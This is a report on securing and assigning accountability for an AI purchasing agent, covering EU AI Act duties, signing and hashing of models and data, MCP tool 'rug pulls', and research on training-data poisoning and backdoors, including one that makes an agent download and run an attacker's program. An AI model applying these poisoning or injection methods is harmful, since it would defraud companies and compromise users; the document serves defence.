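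Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail. As in ETSI's standard, "data poisoning" here means manipulating training data. A forged email could count as an input designed to make the model fail, and an altered registry could fall under the general duty to resist outsiders, but the Act mentions neither. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

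Article 26 covers deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This last duty is the closest the four articles come to covering the supplier registry, but it addresses whether data is suitable, not whether it is true. A fraudster's account number entered in a supplier's record is still relevant data, even though it is false.

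Under Article 25, these duties can pass from one company to another. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. If the purchasing company starts using its agent to evaluate how well its clerks check payments, it could become the provider, because evaluating employees is a high-risk use. It would then have duties under Articles 10 and 15 that it had never planned for. Unless the vendor had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

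The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies its models, tools or other components. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators had provisionally agreed that providers of general-purpose models must also cooperate and that breaches would be punishable. The final amendments include fines for breaches. Under the Act, these fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

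A written agreement is useful because the Act's roles often don't match how companies work together. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles. Even the purchasing agent may depend on a model from one company, software from another, a bank-checking tool from a third and registry software from a fourth.

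None of these four articles applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It may be hard to tell whether giving an agent a new tool or rewriting its system prompt counts as a significant design change.

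Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard was available for high-risk AI at that point, and it covered quality management. Following ETSI's standard may help a company meet Article 15, but the company is not yet presumed to comply by doing so.

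### Management standards and guidance on agents

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority, and the organisation must assess its risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls for data quality, provenance and preparation, and for dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

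For the purchasing company, certification would be good evidence that someone had considered who maintains the supplier registry, but weaker evidence that the registry is correct. The standard applies to all kinds of organisations, so the company would still have to add its own rule on calling suppliers.

In the United States, the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI, and follows the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under these functions, the framework describes outcomes, such as an organisation having established and communicated its security roles, but leaves the organisation to decide who holds those roles. It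 is therefore more useful for finding missing tasks than for deciding who should do them.

The profile is also a preliminary draft, meant to show the direction of the work. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft later in the year. NIST is preparing more practical guidance on which security controls to prioritise for AI systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published guidance in May 2026 that directly addresses accountability for agents. In one scenario, several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One plans the task, another retrieves the data and a third carries it out, but the outcome is wrong. Each agent saw only part of the work and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to determine which component or design choice caused the error.

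The agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and clearly assign responsibility for such errors. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should run where they cannot write to the logs. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. These rules keep an agent under investigation from tampering with the evidence, which is especially important if an attacker is controlling it.

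The guidance divides its audience into developers, vendors and operators, so it doesn't include data custodians either. But it recommends separate roles for agents, such as one that reads data and another that acts on it. The purchasing company could use one agent to read invoices and a second, which never sees the emails, to prepare payments. This would limit what a hidden instruction could do, but a false account number could still pass from the first agent to the second.

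The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is hard to describe that way. A company that followed the advice literally would let the agent match invoices to purchase orders and leave the payments to its staff. A company that lets the agent make payments accepts a risk that six national agencies have advised against, and the person who makes that decision should sign it.

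### A responsibility table for the purchasing agent

A company can turn these duties into a table with one row for each item of steering data. For each item, it has to decide who may write to it, who approves changes, who verifies them and who can order a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version. Suppose the purchasing company runs the model on its own servers, and rents a tool that checks bank accounts from an outside supplier. Its first draft might look like this:

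| Steering data | Who may write | Who approves | Who verifies | Who can order a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer | Head of IT | Security staff, by comparing hashes and repeating tests | Head of IT |
| Training and fine-tuning data | The model's developer; the project team for fine-tuning examples | Accounts manager, for fine-tuning examples | A security analyst who did not prepare the examples | Head of IT, by returning to the earlier model |
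| System prompt | Project team | Accounts manager | Security staff, by comparing the live text with the approved text | Head of IT |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The tool's supplier | The tool's supplier | The tool's supplier |
| Supplier registry | Accounts clerks; the agent may only propose changes | Head of purchasing | Accounts manager, by calling the supplier on a number already on file | Finance director |
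| Retrieved documents | Suppliers, and anyone who can email the company | Head of IT, who decides which mailboxes and folders the agent may read | Security staff, with screening software | Security staff, by removing the document |
| The agent's own notes | The agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The row for the supplier registry has the strongest division of duties. A fraudster who deceives the agent can only get it to propose a change, and a bribed clerk still has to get the change past the head of purchasing and a check by phone. The row for retrieved documents is weaker, which is hard to avoid because nobody can approve every email before the agent reads it. The head of IT approves the sources instead, so the other controls have to allow for some bad documents getting through.

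The company has little control over the developer's training data either. It can ask for the records that ETSI requires and test the finished model, but it has no say over which web pages the developer collects. If it loses confidence in the data, its only option is to switch to another model.

The last column needs some care because a rollback can also do damage. If the finance director restores last month's registry, it will again list any account that a supplier has closed since then. The accounts manager then has to reconfirm every change made since the restored version. Each person who can order a rollback also needs a deputy, since fraudsters can easily time an attack for a public holiday, when that person may be away.

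### An item with no owner

Nobody is responsible for the agent's notes in this draft. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the IT staff may regard the notes as business information while the accounts staff regard them as part of the software.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the company in March to announce a new bank account. The accounts manager calls the supplier, learns that the notice is false and rejects the change, so the registry stays correct. But the agent has already saved a note that this supplier is moving to a new bank and that invoices may show the new account before the registry does. In June, a forged invoice arrives with the fraudster's account number. The agent detects that the number doesn't match the registry, finds its note and treats the mismatch as explained. It then prepares the payment, even though everyone named in the table has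 done their job.

The custodian's role in ETSI's standard covers the notes, because the agent uses them to function. The notes should also appear in the inventory that the standard requires, if the company lists everything the agent reads. If it lists only the files that employees maintain, it will probably miss the notes again.

The company could then make the accounts manager custodian of all notes about suppliers. The project team could block the agent from saving anything about bank accounts, since the registry already holds that information. Security staff could test the block, and the accounts manager could order the removal of any note. When the accounts manager rejects a change of account, that decision should trigger a search for notes based on the false email. The search works only if each note has a date and a source. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking sources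 in current systems, so the company may have to build one.

### A supplier with no contractual duty

The table's row for tool descriptions assigns duties to the tool's supplier, but the supplier has never agreed to any of them. Its standard terms may allow it to change the tool without notice.

This can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the tool only checks that a bank account exists, but its supplier rewrites the description as "confirms supplier accounts" to make the tool sound more useful. The agent then starts accepting invoices with unfamiliar account numbers whenever the tool returns "valid". When the company finds out, it asks for the old description, but the supplier has not kept it and has no obligation to help.

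Neither the standard nor the law fills this gap. ETSI requires due diligence before a company works with an external provider, but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard. Due diligence at the start would not have caught a change that came months later. The AI Act's written agreement would fit better, but the Act requires one only for high-risk systems.

The company therefore has to negotiate the duty itself. The contract could require the supplier to give prompt notice of changes, keep earlier versions for a year, restore one within a few hours of a request, and name a person who will answer such requests at any time. A large supplier may refuse to change its terms for one small customer, and a volunteer project that offers a free tool may have nobody who could sign a contract.

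In that case, the company should take over the duties in the row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. The company can keep its own copy of the tool's description and have the agent load that instead of the supplier's live text. The project team would propose updates, the head of IT would approve them, and security staff would check that the description still matches what the tool does. Security staff would have to repeat that check regularly because the supplier could still change how the tool works without changing the description. For example, they could submit a real account number that belongs to the wrong company.

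## Verifying where data and models came from

A company that keeps its own copy of a tool's description needs a way to check that its agent still loads the approved text. It needs the same check for model weights, fine-tuning examples, the system prompt and the supplier registry. Hashes and signatures make this possible if someone computes them early enough and the agent's software verifies them later.

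Suppose the purchasing company wants to fine-tune its agent on 5,000 old invoices. Under the advice that the National Security Agency and its partners issued in 2025, the work would go roughly in this order:

1. Record where each invoice came from and when, such as the mailbox, the sender and the time of arrival.
2. Hash each invoice immediately, before anyone converts, crops or corrects it.
3. Sign the complete list of hashes, so that nobody can replace an invoice and its hash together.
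4. Log every revision in a ledger that accepts only new entries. If someone blacks out a name on an invoice, the new version gets its own entry and hash, and the person who made the change signs it.
5. Recompute the hashes and check the signatures before every training run.
6. If a check fails, stop the run and audit the whole collection to find out what else has changed.

A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. If a fraudster replaces an invoice on Monday and the project team hashes the collection on Tuesday, every later check will pass. Stopping the training when a check fails is probably the hardest step to follow, because many failures have harmless causes and the team will be tempted to train the model anyway.

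For the supplier registry, "every use" means every payment. Hashing a few thousand supplier records takes almost no time, but hashing the weights of a large model takes much longer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and that the time to hash them on ordinary processors grows in proportion to their size. It says this makes it impractical to sign and check them at every stage of their life, and proposes using graphics processors instead. Its method also arranges the hashes in a tree, so that after a change the computer rechecks only the affected parts.

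### Merkle trees and append-only ledgers

A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes of many files into a single hash, called the root. Take eight supplier records, $F_1$ to $F_8$. The computer hashes each record, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Writing $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two values end to end, the first pair gives

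$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad \text{where } h_1 = H(F_1),\; h_2 = H(F_2)$$

Now suppose someone changes the account number in record 6.

| Level | Hashes | Which of them change |
|---|---|---|
| Records | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4, h_5, h_6, h_7, h_8$ | $h_6$ |
| Pairs | $h_{12}, h_{34}, h_{56}, h_{78}$ | $h_{56}$ |
| Halves | $h_{1234}, h_{5678}$ | $h_{5678}$ |
| Root | $h_{12345678}$ | The root |

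A company that signed the original root will see at once that the data has changed. If it also kept the rest of the tree, it can find the altered record by working down from the top. The left half still matches, so records 1 to 4 are unchanged. The mismatch is in the right half, then in the pair 5 and 6, and then in record 6. The company can hold payments to that supplier while it investigates, instead of stopping payments to all eight.

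The tree also lets an outsider check one record without seeing the others. Suppose an auditor has only the signed root and wants to know whether record 6 belongs to the approved registry. The company supplies the record and three other hashes, $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The auditor hashes the record to get $h_6$, combines it with $h_5$ to get $h_{56}$, combines that with $h_{78}$ to get $h_{5678}$, and combines that with $h_{1234}$. If the result equals the signed root, the record belongs to the registry. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash for the company to supply, so a registry of a million records needs 20.

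A ledger needs a different structure, because the order of its entries matters. In a *hash chain*, each new entry $r_k$ is hashed together with the hash of everything before it:

$$c_k = H(c_{k-1} \,\|\, r_k)$$

If a clerk rewrites entry 40 to hide a change of bank account, $c_{40}$ and every later value change too. Anyone who noted the latest value before the edit can detect the change. The clerk could recompute the whole chain, so the company has to keep copies of the latest value somewhere the clerk can't reach, for instance by emailing it to the outside auditor every evening. The chain can't expose an entry that was false when the clerk first wrote it.

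### Two attacks on web-scale datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned items into datasets that many developers use. A hash stops only one of them.

Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files. Their curators instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker replaces a picture after the curator has looked at it and before a developer downloads it. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain can put any picture at the listed address. The new picture is then paired with the original caption, which is stored in the list.

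Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the items in each for no more than $60 a year. According to the joint guidance, gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs about $60 to $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, Carlini's team bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests and answered them with "not found". In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

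They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The model matched images with text and was much simpler than a purchasing agent, so the 60% figure can't be applied to payments. However, developers of language models also collect material from web pages they don't control, which gives attackers the same cheap route into the training data. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

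The defence is to publish a hash of each picture along with its address. Anyone who downloads the picture can then compute its hash and discard the picture if the two hashes differ. After the researchers contacted them, the curators of six datasets added hashes: four datasets from the LAION family, Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

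One reason for the reluctance is that the check discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the hashes of the originals. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the rest. Rejecting every mismatch would discard about 60% of the surviving pictures to catch a few malicious ones. *Perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the good pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

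*Frontrunning* requires an attacker to control content for only a few minutes. Wikipedia doesn't let developers crawl its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the English edition twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot reaches a page stays in that snapshot permanently. Software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy each one, usually to within about 30 minutes. Using these predictions and records of how long editors took to undo bad edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For smaller editions, the estimates ranged from under 1% to about 25%.

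The researchers made no edits, and they expected that editing limits and bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But an attacker with one target needs far less than that and could try again at the next snapshot.

A hash doesn't help here because the curator computes it after the page has been poisoned. Developers who download the snapshot will get the same hash and correctly conclude that the file hasn't changed. Wikipedia could counter the attack by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back while moderators review recent edits. Carlini and colleagues calculated that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits undone in time from 50% to 90%. They told Wikipedia about the problem, but in May 2025 the joint guidance still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times and urged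 it to adopt these defences.

The purchasing company could make the same mistake. Suppose its agent works from a signed copy of the supplier registry, exported every Friday at six. A fraudster with a clerk's password changes an account number at 5:55 and changes it back at 6:05. The live registry then looks right, but the copy contains the fraudster's number and passes every check for a week. The company should leave any new account number out of the export until the accounts manager has confirmed it.

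General crawls of the web are harder to protect than either kind of dataset because there is no trusted original to hash and no moderator to wait for. Developers who use them have to look for poison in the data itself. A hashed list still requires trust in the curator, who could send one developer a different list with matching hashes, as could anyone who broke into the curator's systems. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the lists in a public log so that developers can confirm they all received the same one.

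### Signed models and unsigned copies

Developers can sign a finished model in much the same way as a dataset. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the leading format on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The company that downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the signed list, and checks that the signature belongs to the developer it expected.

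The developer can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that spares it from guarding a key for years. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (3 December 2026) explains how Sigstore works. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links that identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes. The developer signs the model and throws the key away. A timestamp or public log entry shows that the signature dates from those ten minutes, so people can still verify it years later.

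Some large publishers have adopted model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that the signing format has also been built into Google's model-sharing site Kaggle. Probably fewer companies check the signatures, because *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verifying a model when a server downloads it was still a manual step. Add-on software can block unsigned models from loading, but the purchasing company's head of IT would have to install it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included the model hub Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures led to more of them, that good tools improved their quality, and that publishers who start signing tend to continue.

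Signing only a model's weights leaves the rest of its package open to tampering. A downloaded model usually comes with templates, which determine what text software adds around each request before the model reads it. A fraudster could add a line to a template telling the model to treat account mismatches as resolved, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack of this kind. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

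Many people also run a file that the developer never signed. A large model often won't fit on a company's own hardware, so someone, usually a third party, publishes a compressed or *quantised* copy that stores each weight with fewer digits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for such copies. Of these, 198 contained a usable file, and none published enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. None recorded the compiler and processor settings used, and the format has no field for them.

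This doesn't mean that anyone has tampered with the copies. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for models from four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Until publishers adopt something like it, a dishonest publisher can insert a backdoor while compressing a model and then give the result a valid signature. The purchasing company can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original, compressing it in-house and storing the hash of the result.

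### Bills of materials and content credentials

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets, the model it was built on, its licence and its version. It is useful mainly after someone discovers poisoned data, because a company can then check whether its own model is affected. The records of public training data that ETSI recommends are useful for the same reason.

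Most public models don't come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from the security foundation OWASP to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Full marks on every bill for required fields, such as a serial number, raised that average, while the section on the model's training, limits and intended use averaged about 20%. Only 38,542 of the bills, or 39%, named any dataset.

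Less popular models appear to have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared their training datasets, and about 30% declared the model they were based on. Neither study counted how many publishers issue bills of their own. A dataset's name is weak evidence without a hash, since a name like "invoices-2024" could refer to a clean version or a later, poisoned one.

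*Content credentials*, the signed details of a file's origin and edits, serve a similar purpose for a single picture or other media file. Credentials on a photographed delivery note could show that someone had altered the picture after it was taken. The National Security Agency and its partners recommend credentials for tracking the origins of media and other data. Their value for invoices is limited because a fraudster can send a file without any. They would help the company only if a supplier had agreed to attach them to every invoice, because a missing credential would then be a warning.

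### Pinned tool descriptions and system prompts

*Pinning* means recording the exact approved version of an item and refusing any other. It would be especially useful for tool descriptions, since the agent usually loads them from someone else's server. Many agents load them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server sends the agent each tool's name, description and expected inputs.

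*ChainWatch* (2026) pointed out in July that a server could change these definitions after the user had approved them, and that MCP gave the agent's software no built-in way to detect the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, uses the term "rug pull" for a server that passes its security review with harmless descriptions and later replaces them with poisoned ones. MCP's largest revision came out on 28 July. According to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), it moved security enforcement from the protocol to the people who build and run the systems on either side. A company that wants pinned descriptions should therefore plan to arrange them itself.

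Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) describes a simple check used by a small firm, which stores a hash of each approved tool and compares it with the live version at four every morning. The scan detected a simulated rug pull, in which a tool is changed after approval. It also searches descriptions for suspicious wording, and it caught all 20 poisoned tools that the firm had planted while flagging none of its 42 real ones. With so few real tools, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 7%. The firm acknowledges that a tool poisoned before its first approval would be stored as good. The purchasing company should compare the hashes every time its agent loads a tool, because a description that changes at nine in the morning could otherwise redirect payments until the next morning's scan.

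Another approach is to pin the publisher's key instead of the text. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a scheme in which the publisher signs each release of a tool and the agent's software accepts any release with that signature. This saves work because the company doesn't have to approve each security fix. But it would not have blocked the bank-checking tool's new description, "confirms supplier accounts", because the supplier who rewrote it would also have signed it. For a tool that affects payments, the company is better off pinning the text and accepting some delay to updates.

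Some systems also control which servers an agent may use. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that admits only servers with a signed clearance, limits each server to a list of approved tools, and keeps its audit log in a hash chain. Each clearance covers a whole server, and the system can't yet revoke an individual clearance.

The system prompt is easier to pin because the company writes it. The accounts manager approves the text and signs its hash. At the start of each session, the agent's software checks the prompt against the signed hash and does not run if they differ. Details that change, such as the date or the user's name, have to stay outside the pinned part. The project team can edit the prompt, so without the signature a dishonest member could replace the stored hash as well.

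### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves who approved an item, not that the item is sound. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used software package for computer vision, and the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that these releases carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. Checking the attestations would have correctly confirmed that the files came from Ultralytics, but would not have revealed that they contained malware.

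The attestations were still useful afterwards. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those files had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart and work out how each had got in. An earlier essay, *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026), explains what a signature adds when software already checks hashes. A stored hash can't show that the file was ever the right one, and a signature narrows that gap by ruling out files from anyone who doesn't hold the key or control the signing process.

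A signature's usefulness as evidence also depends on what the signer checked before signing. If the accounts manager signs a supplier's new bank account only after making the required call to the supplier, and the signed entry includes the number called and the time, a valid signature means that the manager vouched for that particular check. The manager could lie, or a fraudster could have taken over the supplier's phone line, but the company would know whom to ask. If a program signed every change automatically, its signatures would be equally valid but would give the company almost no evidence that the accounts were right.

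### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals a signing key can make a false file pass every check in the procedure. The theft also casts doubt on older files, because a backdated signature looks the same as a genuine older one. Only an independent timestamp can distinguish them, and the software has to check it correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) records that one Sigstore program, before a fix in July, could accept new signatures made with an expired key.

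Sigstore's signing keys last only ten minutes, so a stolen key is of little use. But this makes the login a more valuable target, because whoever controls the developer's account, or the automated process that publishes the developer's releases, can request a new certificate at any time. In November 2026 Chainguard found a flaw that made this risk much worse by letting an attacker who stole a single login token forge signatures indefinitely.

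The flaw was in how Sigstore handled Ed25519, a common signature method. An Ed25519 signature consists of two values, $R$ and $S$, and a verifier accepts it if

$$S \cdot B = R + k \cdot A$$

Here $B$ is a fixed public point on a curve, $A$ is the signer's public key, and $k$ is a hash that depends on the signed file. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero in this arithmetic. With that key, $k \cdot A$ is always zero, so the equation no longer depends on the file and one signature is valid for every file. The attacker could get that signature timestamped once, during the ten minutes the certificate was valid, and attach it to new files for years. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, but a company is protected only after it updates its own verification software.

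The purchasing company can limit the damage from any one stolen key. It can use separate keys for the registry, the system prompt and the training data, keep them in hardware that never reveals them, and require two people to sign each change of bank account. It should also keep all of these keys away from the agent. If the agent can call the program that signs registry entries, a fraudster may be able to get a false account signed without stealing a key, just by hiding an instruction in an invoice.

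## Checking training data and models for poisoning

Even with a valid signature, the company's 5,000 old invoices may include bad examples that were there before the project team signed them. The web pages that the model's developer collected may contain some too. Someone therefore has to examine the contents of both, which is harder when an attacker needs only a few bad examples.

### How little poison is enough

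Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

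The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

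The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This casts doubt on advice from the National Security Agency and its partners, who suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison so that the model "forgets" it. However, Souly's team did find that continuing to train for a long time on only clean data slowly weakened one of its backdoors.

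A backdoor that makes a purchasing agent produce gibberish would be a nuisance, but a fraudster would not profit from it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, or whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that even the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

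A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both complex behaviour and post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. In the most effective version, the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and included the command as a routine step whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". A user's request can easily contain such a path, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use.

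With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%, so the attack worked better on larger models. It was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant in something the agent read. The largest agent then issued the command on only 10.5% of requests, and on 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents. Those documents contained slightly more text in total than the 250 in the earlier study. Teaching a model a precise action that persists through post-training therefore seems to require more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish.

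The attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for a comment posted under a web page. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the developer's filters:

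$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is within reach of an automated program.

Graf's team also measured how such comments affect models. When the comments praised one of two rival companies, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas in Hu's experiments they kept more of it. The results probably differ because ordinary fine-tuning data touches on general preferences but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does not change the triggered response.

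The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not constant for every kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the count. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) likewise found that a model's general quality falls as the share of corrupted text grows. A few hundred documents are a realistic threat mainly when they teach a response to something that rarely appears in clean data.

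### Validation and deduplication

The company should start with the checks that are cheapest and easiest to interpret, such as *schema validation*, which tests whether each record has the right fields in the right form. For an old invoice, a program can confirm that the supplier number exists, the invoice date comes before the payment date and the account number has valid check digits. The National Security Agency and its partners recommend similar checks on metadata, the information that describes each item, and suggest filling gaps from trusted reference data. These checks catch many honest errors, but a fraudster's account number will pass if the account is real.

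*Label validation* checks the answer that each example teaches. In the company's fine-tuning data, every invoice has a label giving the action the agent should take, such as "pay" or "hold". The project team can work out the correct action from the registry as it stood on the invoice date, and flag every example labelled "pay" whose account number didn't match. This would expose examples that teach the agent to skip the registry check when it sees a certain phrase, even if the team doesn't know the phrase. It works only if the company has kept old versions of the registry that the attacker couldn't alter.

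Many labels can't be checked by recomputing them from a rule, but some can be checked statistically. Deep k-NN, for example, compares an example's label with the labels of the most similar examples and flags disagreements. *SAGE* (2026) notes that methods of this type, which need no trusted data, tend to discard large amounts of clean data. Most of the text used to pretrain language models has no labels, so developers can't use either check on it.

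*Deduplication* removes repeated items. Hashes find exact copies, and fuzzy matching or clustering finds copies that differ only in formatting or a few words. This stops an attacker who pastes the same paragraph 250 times. But in Graf and colleagues' simulations, a deduplication filter did not change how many planted comments survived. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their most effective documents from combinations of 10,000 topics and 50 styles, so there were few copies to find.

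Some developers go further and have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf's team found that this removed repeated instructions and gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. A rewriting model is supposed to keep a text's meaning, which includes any false claims.

### Removing outliers

After these checks, the project team can look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. The National Security Agency and its partners recommend removing such outliers before every round of training or fine-tuning.

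Crude poison is easy to find with filters. Draganov and colleagues tested two on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". A filter based on unusual word frequencies found all the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. A language model acting as a judge also found them all, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

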